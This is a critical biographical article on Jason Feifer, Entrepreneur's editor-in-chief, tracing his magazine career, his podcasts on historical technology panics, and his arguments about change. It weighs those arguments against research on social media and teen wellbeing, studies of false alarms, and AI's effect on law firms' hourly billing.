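# Jason Feifer: magazine editor, speaker on change and commentator on AI

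## From local newspapers to editor-in-chief of Entrepreneur

Jason Feifer is an American journalist who has been editor-in-chief of *Entrepreneur*, a magazine for people who run their own companies or want to, since October 2016. He also hosts podcasts and gives paid talks to companies, and he has written *Build for Tomorrow*, a book about coping with change. Before *Entrepreneur*, he worked for small newspapers in Massachusetts and then for four other magazines.

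Feifer is not an AI researcher, but his views on AI are of interest partly because many people hear them. In *Press Kit*, he says that his weekly newsletter has 60,000 readers and his podcast *Help Wanted* gets a million downloads a month, and he lists Google, Microsoft and Pfizer among the companies that have hired him to speak. His views are also of interest because he had already made his argument before he applied it to AI. Years before ChatGPT, he was collecting old fears of new inventions for Pessimists Archive, a history podcast.

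That podcast covered technology panics, which are waves of public alarm about a new technology that later look exaggerated. People living through an alarm cannot yet know whether it will look that way. Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video on request, has caused several kinds of alarm. The gravest concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Someone who has studied the fear of bicycles and radio may not have much to tell people who worry about that. Feifer came to the question by way of working in newsrooms.

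### Worcester, Gardner and Holden

Feifer graduated in 2002 from Clark University in Worcester, Massachusetts, where he never much liked sitting in a classroom. In Clark's March 2017 interview *Jason Feifer ’02 on Clark, writing, and the next Big Idea*, he calls working on *WheatBread*, a student-run magazine that no longer exists, his most significant experience at the university. The magazine's staff had no formal training, and he took it over in his senior year. The same year he interned at the *Worcester Telegram & Gazette*, where he worked with professional editors for the first time. The paper made him go live on cable news, which scared him so much that he vowed to get comfortable in front of a camera.

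Feifer's first reporting job was at *The Gardner News*, a daily with a circulation of about 6,000 in north-central Massachusetts, where he covered diners and middle-school plays. He left after about a year. In Young and Profiting's podcast interview *YAPClassic*, he explained that he wanted to work for the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*, and that nobody at either paper was ever going to read his work in Gardner. He told Barry (2021), in *Jason Feifer*, that if he had worked his way up through slightly larger papers, he would have been 89 before he got anywhere.

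So he quit and spent nine months in an apartment next to a graveyard in Holden, Massachusetts, sending story ideas to editors who had never heard of him. He recalled in Son of Blitch's *Ep. 125 w/ Jason Feifer* that the rent was $500 a month. His first major piece went to the health section of the *Washington Post*. By his account, he read the section until he knew what it covered and how, then looked for an idea that fit but that the editors had not just run. According to Clark University's report on a talk he gave there in 2017, a conversation with a *Post* editor then taught him that saying he could do the work was not enough, so he wrote an extensive outline and found his sources before he had the assignment. He went on to write for the *Boston Globe*, the Associated Press and the *New York Times*.

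On his website, Feifer goes straight from those cold pitches to a career in national magazines. But he told Barry that nine months of pitching had brought him bylines but not much of a living, and that he was lonely, so he took a job at another small newspaper, which he did not name, and freelanced on the side. Clark's report of the 2017 talk describes him as a reporter at both *The Gardner News* and the *Telegram & Gazette*, which could make the Worcester paper his second employer or could refer to the internship. A contributor's note at The Morning News, an online magazine, describes him as a reporter in Massachusetts who had already written for the *Times*, the *Post* and *Salon*. One of his pieces there discusses Kaavya Viswanathan, the student novelist at the center of a plagiarism scandal in 2006, so his newspaper years probably lasted until about then.

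### Choosing jobs for the skill

Feifer told both Barry and Young and Profiting that he worked at *Boston* magazine, *Men's Health*, *Fast Company*, *Maxim* and *Entrepreneur*, in that order. This agrees with *Q&A* (Roush, 2019), in which he calls *Men's Health* and *Fast Company* his first two national magazine jobs. Two biographical notes list the jobs out of chronological order. His press kit puts *Boston* last, and *Entrepreneur magazine names new editor* (Roush, 2016), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, names *Fast Company* before *Men's Health*.

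The years are less certain. *Jason Feifer*, Boston magazine's list of his stories, includes one about the "new" free daily *BostonNow*, which launched in 2007, so he was writing for the magazine by then. He made all his moves between *Boston* and *Entrepreneur* within the next eight years.

| Publication | Post | When |
|---|---|---|
| *The Gardner News* | Reporter | About a year, soon after graduating in 2002 |
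| A second small newspaper | Reporter | Probably until about 2006 |
| *Boston* | Writer and editor | By 2007 |
| *Men's Health* | Senior editor | Between *Boston* and *Fast Company* |
| *Fast Company* | Senior editor | Between *Men's Health* and *Maxim* |
| *Maxim* | Deputy editor | Before November 2015 |
| *Entrepreneur* | Executive editor | From November 2015 |
| *Entrepreneur* | Editor-in-chief | From October 2016 |

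Feifer explains his moves among a city magazine, a fitness magazine, a business magazine and a men's magazine by saying that he paid no attention to their subjects. In his first reporting job he decided he would work at the *New York Times*, and in his second that he would be a columnist, but neither happened. He told Clark University the rule he eventually arrived at: "Don't think about your destination; think about your skillset."

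Feifer had no particular interest in Boston, but at *Boston* he would learn to write for a magazine. He did not care about health either, but *Men's Health* was good at packaging, which means building a page or section around one idea from many short pieces (a headline, a list, a chart, a sidebar, captions), so that a reader can start anywhere and still get the point. He went to *Fast Company*, which he had never read, to learn to write and edit stories of about 3,000 words. He called *Maxim* "a disgusting magazine" in the Young and Profiting interview, but it had an opening for a deputy editor, and he had yet to learn to manage people.

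Feifer is the only source for most of this tidy story, and he tells it to audiences who have come for career advice. The rule is also hard to fail, because almost any job teaches something. In the story's favor, he can say what he lacked at the time of each move, and the step from senior editor to deputy editor at *Maxim* fits his account of wanting to manage. But restlessness would also explain the same moves. He told Roush that *Men's Health* and *Fast Company* were both "carrying the ball" jobs, in which he did what his predecessor had done, and that he quickly lost interest in such work. He told Barry that he had long wanted to be a good features editor, became one, and then felt trapped by it.

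He calls the second half of the rule "work your next job". He argues that every worker has two sets of opportunities. Set A is whatever the boss asks for, and Set B is everything within reach that nobody has asked for. He says Set B always matters more, because a person who does only Set A stays qualified only for the present job. His best example comes from *Fast Company*, which had hired him to edit print features and the short items at the front of the magazine. When the company started a video team, he joined in without being asked, with almost no experience on camera, and ended up creating two series. Years later, when he was interviewing to run *Entrepreneur*, the company liked that he could represent the brand on camera and on stage. He says this was one of several reasons he got the post. This example is better evidence than the tidy list of magazines, because it shows that he picked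 up a particular skill for no clear purpose and an employer later wanted it.

### Running Entrepreneur

Feifer joined *Entrepreneur* in November 2015 as executive editor, its second-ranking editorial post. The magazine wanted an overhaul, and he told Roush that he had come to prefer "molten environments", which he could still help shape. Amy Cosper, the editor-in-chief for more than eight years, left in August 2016, and Feifer sought the job. Roush reported his promotion on October 14, 2016. According to Orange County Business Journal's *New Editor-in-Chief for Entrepreneur*, the publisher, Entrepreneur Media, is based in Irvine, California, Feifer worked from New York, and the magazine was about to enter its fortieth year.

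Some later accounts get the date of his appointment wrong. Decoding AQ (2023), a podcast about adaptability, credited him in May of that year with seven and a half years as editor-in-chief. That figure counts from late 2015, when he joined the magazine, but he had been in charge for only a little over six and a half years. Entrepreneur's *Jason Feifer*, his author page, still lists him as editor-in-chief, as does his own website. He also runs his own media company and helps run a coaching business for founders of consumer-goods companies. He told Son of a Blitch that he could afford to leave *Entrepreneur* tomorrow but liked the work and considered the title an honor.

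Feifer told Young and Profiting that an editor-in-chief controls everything editorial that the magazine puts out and acts as the face of the brand. But when he spoke to Barry in April 2021, a planned cover had just fallen through and he had two features to write himself. *Entrepreneur*'s staff was "tiny", much smaller than at any magazine where he had worked before, and he had reorganized the work to suit it. At *Boston*, he used to stay until two in the morning in the week before printing, writing twenty versions of a photo caption because his editor thought it could be funnier. At *Maxim*, the staff reviewed the same photographs over and over. Feifer got rid of most of that work, reasoning that nobody has ever bought a magazine for its captions, and let his creative director make design decisions without him.

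The larger change was in the magazine's intended audience. *Entrepreneur* had been a small-business magazine, because for decades "entrepreneur" had meant a small-business owner. Feifer thought the word had become an identity that anybody who "hustles and creates" might claim, and he widened the coverage to match. He told Roush that some readers only dream of going out on their own, some have just started, and others have run companies for years and want to see what their peers are doing. He said they share the emotional experience, particularly the feeling of being "lonely and crazy". The broader definition was presumably good for circulation. It also included Feifer, who told Clark University that he wasn't an entrepreneur in the old sense but certainly was in the new one.

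He judges a story by whether somebody has solved a problem in their own business in a way that a reader in another trade could copy. His favorite example is the inventor of a butter dish with a hinged lid, whose market research interested him more than the dish. The inventor could not afford the $10,000 quoted for the research, but noticed that airports are full of people with nothing to do and questioned passengers at the gates before each flight. Feifer told Barry that *Fast Company*, when he worked there, would have asked whether a company was changing its industry, whereas *Entrepreneur* asks what its founder figured out.

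The print magazine dropped two issues a year. Feifer told Talking Biz News that the "magazine purist" in him was sad to lose them, though he thought a redesign more than made up for it. He was more cheerful by 2019, when he said in Babson Thought & Action's *Jason Feifer*, a profile from Babson College, that advertising sales were well up that year and that people still value storytelling that works best away from the distractions of the web. But he also said the instability of print was a big reason he made podcasts.

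### Adaptability

In a 2017 Clark interview, Feifer named adaptability as the one quality that sets truly successful entrepreneurs apart. He said people who start several successful companies often start ones that seem to have nothing to do with each other, but each was the right business for its time. Technology, markets and tastes keep changing, so founders must be willing to change with them to succeed.

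Feifer did not come to this view through research. He recalled on Son of a Blitch that after he became editor-in-chief, people kept asking him what successful people have in common. He realized that they saw him as someone with access to everybody, and decided that he needed an answer. He did have wide access, and an editor who talks to founders every week may well notice patterns that others miss. But an editor looking for stories about solved problems will not meet many founders who kept adapting and failed anyway. The argument is also somewhat circular. If success is the proof that a business suited its time, then every successful business will count as well adapted.

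Feifer cites Sam Calagione of the Dogfish Head brewery in Delaware as an admirable example of playing the long game. The brewery's 60 Minute IPA was a hit, and Calagione worried that Dogfish Head would become known for a single beer and fail if tastes changed. He limited production of the bestseller so that customers might try the others. The brewery kept growing, and the Boston Beer Company bought it for $300 million in 2019. Limiting production did prepare the brewery for change, but it also meant not giving customers what they were asking for at the time, and most people would probably think a founder who did that and failed was stubborn.

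"As much as I preach embracing change, I fall victim to that negativity," Feifer said in the Babson profile. When Clark's interviewer asked him in 2017 where the next big idea would come from, he talked about New York in the 1800s, when horses left hundreds of tons of manure on the streets every day and the leading innovators of the time could not fix the problem. The car fixed it, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. Feifer did not mention the problems that cars caused, and concluded that no one can say in advance where an innovation will come from or how it will improve the world.

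## The podcast and essays on why people fear new technology

When Feifer told Clark's interviewer about the manure, he was already collecting such stories for a podcast. In 2016 he had come across Pessimists Archive, a Twitter feed of old newspaper clippings in which people complained about bicycles and cars. In the Charles Koch Foundation's profile of the show, *Pessimists Archive* (2019), he recalled that the feed felt like something he had made himself "in a parallel universe". He contacted Louis Anslow, who ran the feed, and they developed a podcast on the same subject. Feifer wrote, produced and hosted it, and Anslow, a digital archivist, shared the reading. By early 2019 they had covered 16 topics, from the Walkman to chain stores. Timber's *A Breakthrough in Growth From Advertising*, an article on how the show found its audience, reported about 50,000 listeners an episode.

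Feifer renamed the podcast Build for Tomorrow around the end of 2020. Episodes from that summer have the old name, and Quill Podcasting's review of February 2, 2021, *Build For Tomorrow (formerly Pessimists Archive)*, has the new one. In Build For Tomorrow's *Did Pessimists Archive Change Its Name?*, he explained that the show was optimistic and needed a name to match. He also told Boulder Weekly, in *‘Build For Tomorrow’*, that he and Anslow had to do what they were always preaching. Later episodes went beyond technology to cover learning styles and how to stop obsessing over mistakes. The last item in the feed of Feifer's *Build For Tomorrow*, from March 14, 2023, directs listeners to his new show, *Help Wanted*. He also hosted *Problem Solvers* for *Entrepreneur*. On that show, business owners describe a crippling problem and how they got past it, according to the podcaster Corey Cambridge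 in *Build For Tomorrow (Formerly Pessimists Archive)*.

The social media feeds kept the old name, and Anslow still runs Pessimists Archive as a newsletter, with posts up to November 2026. Several posts draw parallels with AI. In March 2026, when New York City was moving to ban legal advice from AI, Anslow wrote about the time New York banned free legal advice over the radio.

### Three causes of fear

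Feifer set out the show's argument in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, published in the *Washington Post* on November 30, 2018. It begins with the phonograph, which Philadelphia banned from a city park in 1890 for fear that it would injure people's ears. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa predicted that children whose mothers played them records instead of singing lullabies would grow into "human phonographs". Feifer says that after years of reading such warnings, he and Anslow concluded that people have little idea what an innovation will do in the long term, and that the effect is "almost never as bad as predicted". The warnings can also do harm. Nineteenth-century doctors told women that novels could drive them insane and that cycling could displace the uterus, and Feifer thinks the purpose was to keep women from reading and getting around.

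He then gives three causes for the habit. One is that people expect a new thing to replace whatever it affects. In the 1920s a Princeton dean complained that the car was eroding morals, since young people could drive somewhere other than church on Sundays. Feifer answers that technology almost never replaces things completely. People use it where it helps, and they drive to church as well as to other places.

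Another cause is that people mistake a change of form for the loss of something they value. Older people see the young texting instead of calling and fear that communication is dying, when it has only taken a form they don't recognize. Feifer's examples here are all recent, but the Walkman is a historical one, since a newspaper asked in a 1981 headline whether personal headphones would lead to "a world of silence".

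The remaining cause is protectionism. When umbrellas appeared in England in the mid-eighteenth century, the drivers of horse-drawn cabs, who did their best business in the rain, mocked them as effeminate.

All this explains why people would raise an alarm even about something harmless, but it doesn't show that any particular alarm is false. The cab drivers had a selfish reason to sneer at umbrellas, but people with selfish reasons are sometimes right. New things also sometimes replace old ones, as cars replaced the horse-drawn cabs that had survived the umbrella. And if people really have little idea what an innovation will do, they will also fail to foresee some of the harm.

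Feifer concedes part of this. "Maybe these fears will turn out to be justified," he writes of the worry about screens and social media, but his case depends heavily on the poor record of earlier fears. He ends by asking for reasonable conversations about boundaries for children and about making new technology safer, instead of "meaningless resistance".

### Orben's cycle

In 2020 Feifer found a theory of why the same fears keep coming back. The episode "What Will We Fear Next?" is about Amy Orben, a psychologist who had started a doctorate at Oxford and turned to social media and teenagers' mental health because the question felt urgent. While looking for a historical anecdote to open her thesis, she found a 1941 article by Mary Preston, an American pediatrician. Preston had studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio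 and at the movies. Orben told Feifer it was exactly the conversation she had been having for three years, but from 80 years earlier.

She named the pattern the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics, after the man in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill for ever. Feifer explained it on the show and again in an essay for Future, a publication of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which ran it as an excerpt from his 2022 book. In his version the cycle has four steps:

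1. A new technology changes the behavior of people whom others see as vulnerable, usually children, and the public connects the change with some larger worry already in the air.
2. Politicians join in, because blaming a manufacturer is easier than dealing with inequality and doesn't offend voters.
3. Politicians want answers quickly and grants follow, so scientists rush to study the technology.
4. The press and politicians seize on early results before other scientists have had time to check them. The argument settles nothing, and then a newer technology comes along.

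Feifer illustrates the second step with Mayor Fiorello La Guardia of New York taking a sledgehammer to pinball machines. Feifer dates the pinball scare to the 1950s, but La Guardia left office in 1945. Comic books are a better example. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate investigation in the 1950s that they were an important cause of juvenile delinquency, and the censorship that followed held the industry back for decades. Later scholars found serious faults in Wertham's research. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, adds that adolescent aggression remained a problem after the restrictions, and that people then blamed video games and song lyrics.

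### How bad is social media for teenagers?

Feifer's best evidence that the latest panic is also exaggerated is a study by Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds*, it appeared on January 14, 2019 and used three large sets of survey data from 2007 to 2016, with 355,358 respondents in all. Such surveys include so many questions that a researcher can choose among many measures of technology use and well-being, and many factors to adjust for. Feifer puts the number of possible analyses at 600 million. Someone who tries only a few can easily find an alarming result or a reassuring one. Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which means running a great many defensible analyses and judging the results together.

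They found that more use of digital technology went with lower well-being, but that it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between adolescents, a correlation of about 0.06. In *Improving Transparency*, the version in her thesis, Orben judged the effects probably too small to warrant a policy change. Cosmos' *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes* reported that bullying's link with well-being was 4.3 times as strong as technology's, and that the link for regularly eating potatoes was about the same as technology's. Feifer told his listeners that the internet is just as bad for a young mind as a potato.

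The joke overstates the study's findings. Orben and Przybylski measured correlations across all digital technology, so they could neither show nor rule out that social media causes harm. They also relied on teenagers' estimates of their own use, a method Feifer calls ridiculous, and random errors in such estimates usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. The 0.4% figure may also matter more than it sounds. Suppose that half of all teenagers are heavy users, that three in ten teenagers have serious symptoms of depression, and that the rate is 6 percentage points higher among heavy users than among other teenagers. Heavy use would then explain only about half a percent of the variation in who has these symptoms, but most parents would care about six additional cases per 100 heavy users.

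*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 study that followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne, has since found a gap of that size. Among those who spent more than two hours a day on social media, 6.3 more per 100 reported high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who spent less than one hour. The risks were greatest at 12 and 13. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (2026) followed 2,350 pupils in London. Those who spent over three hours a day on social networks at age 11 or 12 had about 1.5 times the odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15, compared with those who spent half an hour or less. Following the same children over time helps to establish whether the social media use or the symptoms came first, but it cannot rule out another cause of both, such as trouble at home.

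Experiments give less support to the fear of social media. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues, 2025) reports that randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. But it argues that reviews calling the concerns overstated put too much trust in those trials. Measurement has improved slowly. *Time Out* (Sursely, Baran and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 217 studies and found that 61% measured social media use only by time spent.

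The public argument has continued regardless. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. This is weak evidence of harm, because parents would presumably say much the same during a groundless panic. Australia banned social media for under-16s in December 2025, and Dazed's *Is a social media ban the answer?* (2026) reported in June that the British government planned to follow. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, argues that the Australian ban was unnecessary and didn't work. PhillyVoice's *Can social media bans protect young people's mental health?* (2026) also found little sign of protection in the early data. But it reported that children were finding ways around the ban, and data on children who still use social media can't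 show what happens when they stop. The evidence now points to a small average association, perhaps larger for younger adolescents, but the cause is still disputed. Feifer was right in 2020 to doubt the talk of catastrophe, but he was too quick to treat the matter as closed.

### What Orben wanted done

Feifer reports Orben's main request fairly. She told him that if researchers need five years to understand a technology, they should start collecting data at the first inkling of a panic. In her paper, though, she faults the cycle largely for delaying useful policy. By the time scientists have good evidence of harm, a technology may be so much a part of daily life that governments can hardly change it.

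Orben suggests that a "science court" of experts might recommend policies before the evidence is complete, while other researchers watch the results and correct mistakes. She also wants theories that carry over from one technology to the next, and wants researchers to specify which use of a technology they are studying, for whom and over what period. She considers it extreme to restrict every technology until its makers prove it safe, but writes that if truly harmful technologies do not exist yet, they eventually will.

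In the Future essay, Feifer says Orben is not telling her peers to do better, only to recognize their weaknesses, though her paper calls for "radical change" in the field. He then turns her theory into advice for individuals. He tells readers to make a note whenever they love something they expected to hate, and to reread it the next time they feel reluctant. "All you need to do is say yes," he writes. Orben uses the boulder to represent the work that psychologists do on each technology and then lose, but Feifer uses it to represent the reader's own resistance to change. His advice may well help someone who is putting off learning new software, but it can't help a parent or a regulator decide whether a product is safe.

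Orben has since moved further from that use of her work. With J. Nathan Matias of Cornell, she published *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025) in *Science*. According to the University of Cambridge, they argue that technology companies use the slow pace of research to resist regulation, much as oil and chemical companies did. They propose public registries of harms and a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which would let governments start testing remedies sooner. They would require even less evidence if a company obstructed independent research. Orben and Feifer both want to end the cycle, but she would do it partly by acting earlier on suspected harms.

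### Guessing the next panic

In the second half of the episode, Feifer asked two guests what most people were not yet aware of but would find alarming in five to ten years, and both named AI first. The guests were Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology columnist who had agreed to play the worrier, and Peter Diamandis, the optimist, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions.

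Roose had spent that morning using GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to conduct pretend interviews with Mark Zuckerberg. He thought the answers would pass the Turing test, meaning that a person could not tell them from a human's. He expected most people to first encounter such systems in customer service, perhaps without knowing it, and worried about their use during an election or civil unrest. ChatGPT came out a little over two years later, so he had picked the right technology, and it reached the public sooner than the question implied.

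Diamandis predicted that within five years it would be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose a patient without AI, and that by 2030 every company would be either fully using AI or bankrupt. He compared fast-moving technologies to the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and left room for small mammals. Feifer accepted that people would lose their jobs and that new ones might not come immediately.

The guests' other answers were about technology that collects or uses too much information about people. Roose mentioned facial recognition sold to the police and recommendation systems that make more and more of people's choices for them. Diamandis expected links between brains and computers, and so many sensors that nobody would have real privacy. He thought this loss of privacy might make people behave better.

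Feifer didn't say which of these worries he shared. He said his views in 2020 were irrelevant to 2030, because nobody can predict the circumstances in which people will use a technology. That modesty is reasonable, but it is as much a reason to doubt reassurance as to doubt alarm. Roose had a better argument for listening to critics. He said that after years of complaints about Facebook and Twitter, the founders of the next social networks would think about hate speech much earlier. If he is right, some alarms look exaggerated afterward because people acted on them.

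### Counting the alarms that proved right

Feifer told the Charles Koch Foundation that the conclusion from the history he covered was obvious: "if they were wrong then, today's people are likely wrong, too". In the same interview he said his ground rule was that the show would cover only things that are "totally settled", to the point that nobody remembers anyone objecting. He had to be talked into the one exception, an episode on vaccines.

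The rule made for a funny podcast, but the archive can't show how often alarms fail, however long it gets, because it leaves out the alarms that proved right. If an archive held 60 failed alarms and only 6 other alarms had proved right, the failure rate would be about 91%. If 60 others had proved right, it would be 50%.

There are also many cases in which fear of a new technology was justified. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes warnings about asbestos, radiation and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and its second volume (2013) adds leaded petrol. Some of those warnings went unheeded because businesses fought them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recalls that tobacco and asbestos companies concealed and muddied research on their products for decades, and predicts much the same from technology companies. Feifer's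 account of protectionism, which covers cab drivers who disparaged umbrellas, leaves out manufacturers who disparage warnings about their own products.

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in that second volume, covers 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms. They checked each case against the science. About a third were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight.

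Hansen and Tickner's results don't give a failure rate for technology panics either, because they looked only at health and the environment and counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated in response. They therefore excluded the false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, even though it frightened a great many people. Most of Feifer's cases would also fall outside their definition, either because no government regulated in response or because the supposed harm was moral.

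Feifer's best reply would be to narrow his claim. Asbestos and lead are poisons, whereas he is mostly concerned with the fear that a new pastime, medium or convenience will corrupt the young or dissolve society. Such fears about novels, chess, radio and the Walkman look mistaken today. His archive also supports a point that doesn't depend on how often fears prove wrong. If people panic about harmless inventions as readily as about harmful ones, the panic is hardly evidence of danger, and anyone who is worried must offer something more specific. This is a good argument against believing a warning because everybody is repeating it, but it gives no reason to dismiss a warning that comes with evidence.

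Feifer also makes an argument that does not depend on the archive. He told Boulder Weekly that modern human behavior is about 50,000 years old, so it is "statistically unlikely" that everything changes in the small fragment of time when we happen to be alive. That would be persuasive if change came evenly. But people who were alive when factories and electricity arrived would have been wrong to reason that their own time could not be special.

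The best-known use of the archive in the debate about AI was in an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm published Future. He released the essay, which ran to nearly 7,000 words, on June 6, 2023, three months after Feifer ended his podcast. Fortune (2023) reported that he likened the fear of AI to a moral panic. Writing for a16z, his firm's website, Andreessen credited "the fine folks at Pessimists Archive" with documenting such panics and said that their history made the pattern "vividly clear".

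Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. But he also calls a moral panic irrational "by its very nature", and he applies that label to the fear of AI before examining the particular risks. He then examines those risks one by one, and the examples of the bicycle and the radio cannot support his arguments about them. He suspects many people who warn about AI of having something to gain, but he also has something to gain because he invests in AI companies.

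## From talks on change to advice about AI

Feifer had already turned the archive's stories into advice by the time Andreessen borrowed from it. His book *Build for Tomorrow*, published in September 2022, alternates between people who once feared cars or coffee and present-day entrepreneurs who coped with a shock. He told Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, that he had pitched it as *You Come From the Future*, meaning that everyone alive today is comfortable with things that frightened someone in the past. His publisher preferred the name of the podcast.

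### Four phases of change

The book's scheme came out of the pandemic, when business owners were all going through the same change at once and Feifer could compare how they handled it. He concluded that everyone passes through four phases, and that people differ mainly in how fast they do it:

1. Panic: people see only what they are losing.
2. Adaptation: they look at what is now available and try to meet the new needs around them.
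3. New normal: they have a routine again, and it feels familiar.
4. Wouldn't go back: they have gained something so valuable that they would refuse to return to the time before it.

In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Feifer gave the example of a wig shop in Baltimore. When the pandemic stopped walk-in visits, the owner tried seeing customers by appointment, an idea she had always dismissed as a nuisance for them, and sales rose. Most buyers wanted wigs for religious or medical reasons and had never liked trying them on in front of strangers.

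Feifer attributes the panic to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If losses count double, for example, a change that takes away two good things and brings three will feel like a net loss. He likes to cite a study in which some people started with a plain cheese pizza and could pay to add toppings, while others started with a fully loaded pizza and could remove toppings to save money. In both the United States and Italy, the second group ended up with more toppings and a bigger bill. Loss aversion may explain this, but so may inertia, since both groups stayed fairly close to where they began.

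He also tells a self-deprecating story about buying two bitcoins at $4,000 each and selling them at $16,000 each. As the price kept climbing, he got so angry that he couldn't listen to news about it. He had made about $24,000, but he was upset about losing money he had never had.

Feifer says that people in a panic extrapolate the loss, as Sousa did when he argued that the phonograph would produce a generation of mechanical children. Feifer suggests extrapolating the gain instead. He also separates the fear of losing something from the fear of not finding the next solution fast enough, which a person can at least act on. He told Rotman that the entrepreneurs who adapted well were terrified too, but had more faith that something valuable lay ahead.

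But gains are no easier to foresee than losses, as Feifer found when he consulted Warren Hatch, who runs the forecasting company Good Judgment. Hatch asked him for the earliest and latest years in which Gandhi could have been born. Feifer had no idea and guessed 1940 and 1955, but Gandhi was born in 1869. Someone who knows nothing about Gandhi should give a range of centuries, and Feifer concluded that people should work out what they don't know before they decide anything. He told this story when Human Progress asked him how to tell whether a change is worthwhile, given that some are bad. It is a good lesson about overconfidence, but it doesn't help people recognize changes they should refuse.

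Feifer's scheme does not allow for such a change. According to CUES, an association for credit-union executives that has promoted him as a speaker, he argues that every change can lead to a "wouldn't go back" moment. A shopkeeper who went bankrupt in the pandemic would probably want to go back, but Feifer can always say that anyone who hasn't reached that moment is still adapting.

His advice on identity is more convincing. He tells people in the middle of a big change to start with what won't change, and to put it in one sentence that doesn't mention their present job. He used to think of himself as a newspaper reporter, then as a magazine editor, and felt lost each time the label stopped fitting. His sentence now is "I tell stories in my own voice." It doesn't tie him to magazines or podcasts, so he can lose either and keep his sense of purpose. Generative AI is a harder test than the decline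 of print because it can produce stories too, which leaves him relying on the words "in my own voice."

### Speaking for a living

Feifer sells these ideas to employers through talks and workshops. On *Help Your Team Embrace the Future*, a page advertising them, he promises to be memorable, fun and "actionable", and calls himself "a nonstop optimism machine". He offers to help employees write a mission statement, find more motivation at work and explain new ideas to colleagues. Penguin Random House names Microsoft, Pfizer, Chipotle, DraftKings and the website builder Wix among the companies where he has taught. He has also been listed as a speaker at The Event Planner Expo, a trade show.

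Companies often bring him in when they are growing fast or reorganizing, and he finds employees who miss the days when everybody fit into one conference room. He tells them that they have forgotten the bad parts, relying on fading affect bias, the finding that the feelings attached to bad memories fade sooner than those attached to good ones. This is a fair warning about nostalgia, but a particular employee may still have been better off before. The employer paying for the talk is also usually the one who made the change.

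Feifer spent more and more of his public appearances talking about AI. On a New Year episode of the a16z podcast, he presented six frameworks for thinking about resistance to change and commented only at the end on current technologies that were meeting pushback. In May 2023, he spent about four minutes of a 34-minute appearance on Decoding AQ discussing AI and earlier revolutions. By mid-2026, his interview on the podcast of the payroll company Paychex, *Entrepreneur’s Jason Feifer*, was almost entirely about AI.

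### The lawyers and their hours

Feifer told Paychex about a talk he gave in San Francisco soon after ChatGPT came out. A law firm had invited him to its retreat, where he gave hundreds of lawyers his usual speech about change. When he took questions, they all asked about ChatGPT, and afterward he asked the firm's chief executive why. The chief executive said the lawyers had a worry they didn't want to say aloud. They charge by the hour, and if AI could write a legal motion, or help them write it much faster, they would have fewer hours to bill.

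"Fantastic," Feifer replied. Clients hate hourly bills, and he thinks the practice has survived only because nobody had enough incentive to replace it. People throw out a broken appliance at home, he says, but "if something breaks in your business, you tend to keep it". He said AI was about to break something that was "already broken", and whoever came up with a replacement would have an advantage. In October 2023, on DataFramed, a podcast from the training company DataCamp, he predicted that the first law firm to replace billable hours would see a windfall.

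For example, if a brief takes ten hours at $600 an hour, the client pays $6,000. If AI cuts the work to five hours, a firm that bills by the hour gets $3,000. A firm that charges a fixed $4,500 saves its client a quarter of the old price and earns $900 for each hour it works. It still takes in less on that brief than before, so it makes more money overall only if it can fill the other five hours with paying work, which its lower prices might well help it do.

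So far, though, the firms that kept billing by the hour have done very well. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which uses financial data from 184 firms, found that the average firm's profits rose 13% in 2025 and its hourly rates 7.3%. About 90% of clients' legal spending still goes through standard hourly arrangements. The boom owed a lot to tariffs and new regulations, which increased demand for legal work, so it doesn't prove that hourly billing is the best way to profit from AI. But it gave firms little reason to try anything else. Large firms had still not changed by August 2026, when LawFuel published *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026).

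Thomson Reuters also offers two explanations that Feifer's story leaves out. One is that firms already write off much of their junior lawyers' time because clients won't pay for it, so AI can remove some of those hours without costing the firm anything. The other is that clients may hate hourly billing but still find it the easiest way to compare prices. They ask for new kinds of pricing, but when a firm proposes a fixed fee, their purchasing departments divide it by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rate.

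The lawyers in San Francisco may have had the effect backwards, at least for now. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* projects that lawyers will record 42% of their working day as billable in 2026, up from 39% in 2025. Clio, which sells software to law firms, doesn't show that AI caused the increase. It also reports that firms using its AI take in 8.1% more revenue per responsible lawyer than comparable firms, but that may be because prosperous firms buy more software.

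Some evidence supports Feifer. Thomson Reuters says that firms that have moved toward fixed fees, subscriptions or payment by results report better profitability, though it gives no figures and sells AI tools to lawyers. Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026) puts fixed fees at 53% of matters in Britain and Ireland and hourly billing at 32%. Lawyers can evidently work without billing by the hour, although a count of matters gives a simple will the same weight as a corporate takeover.

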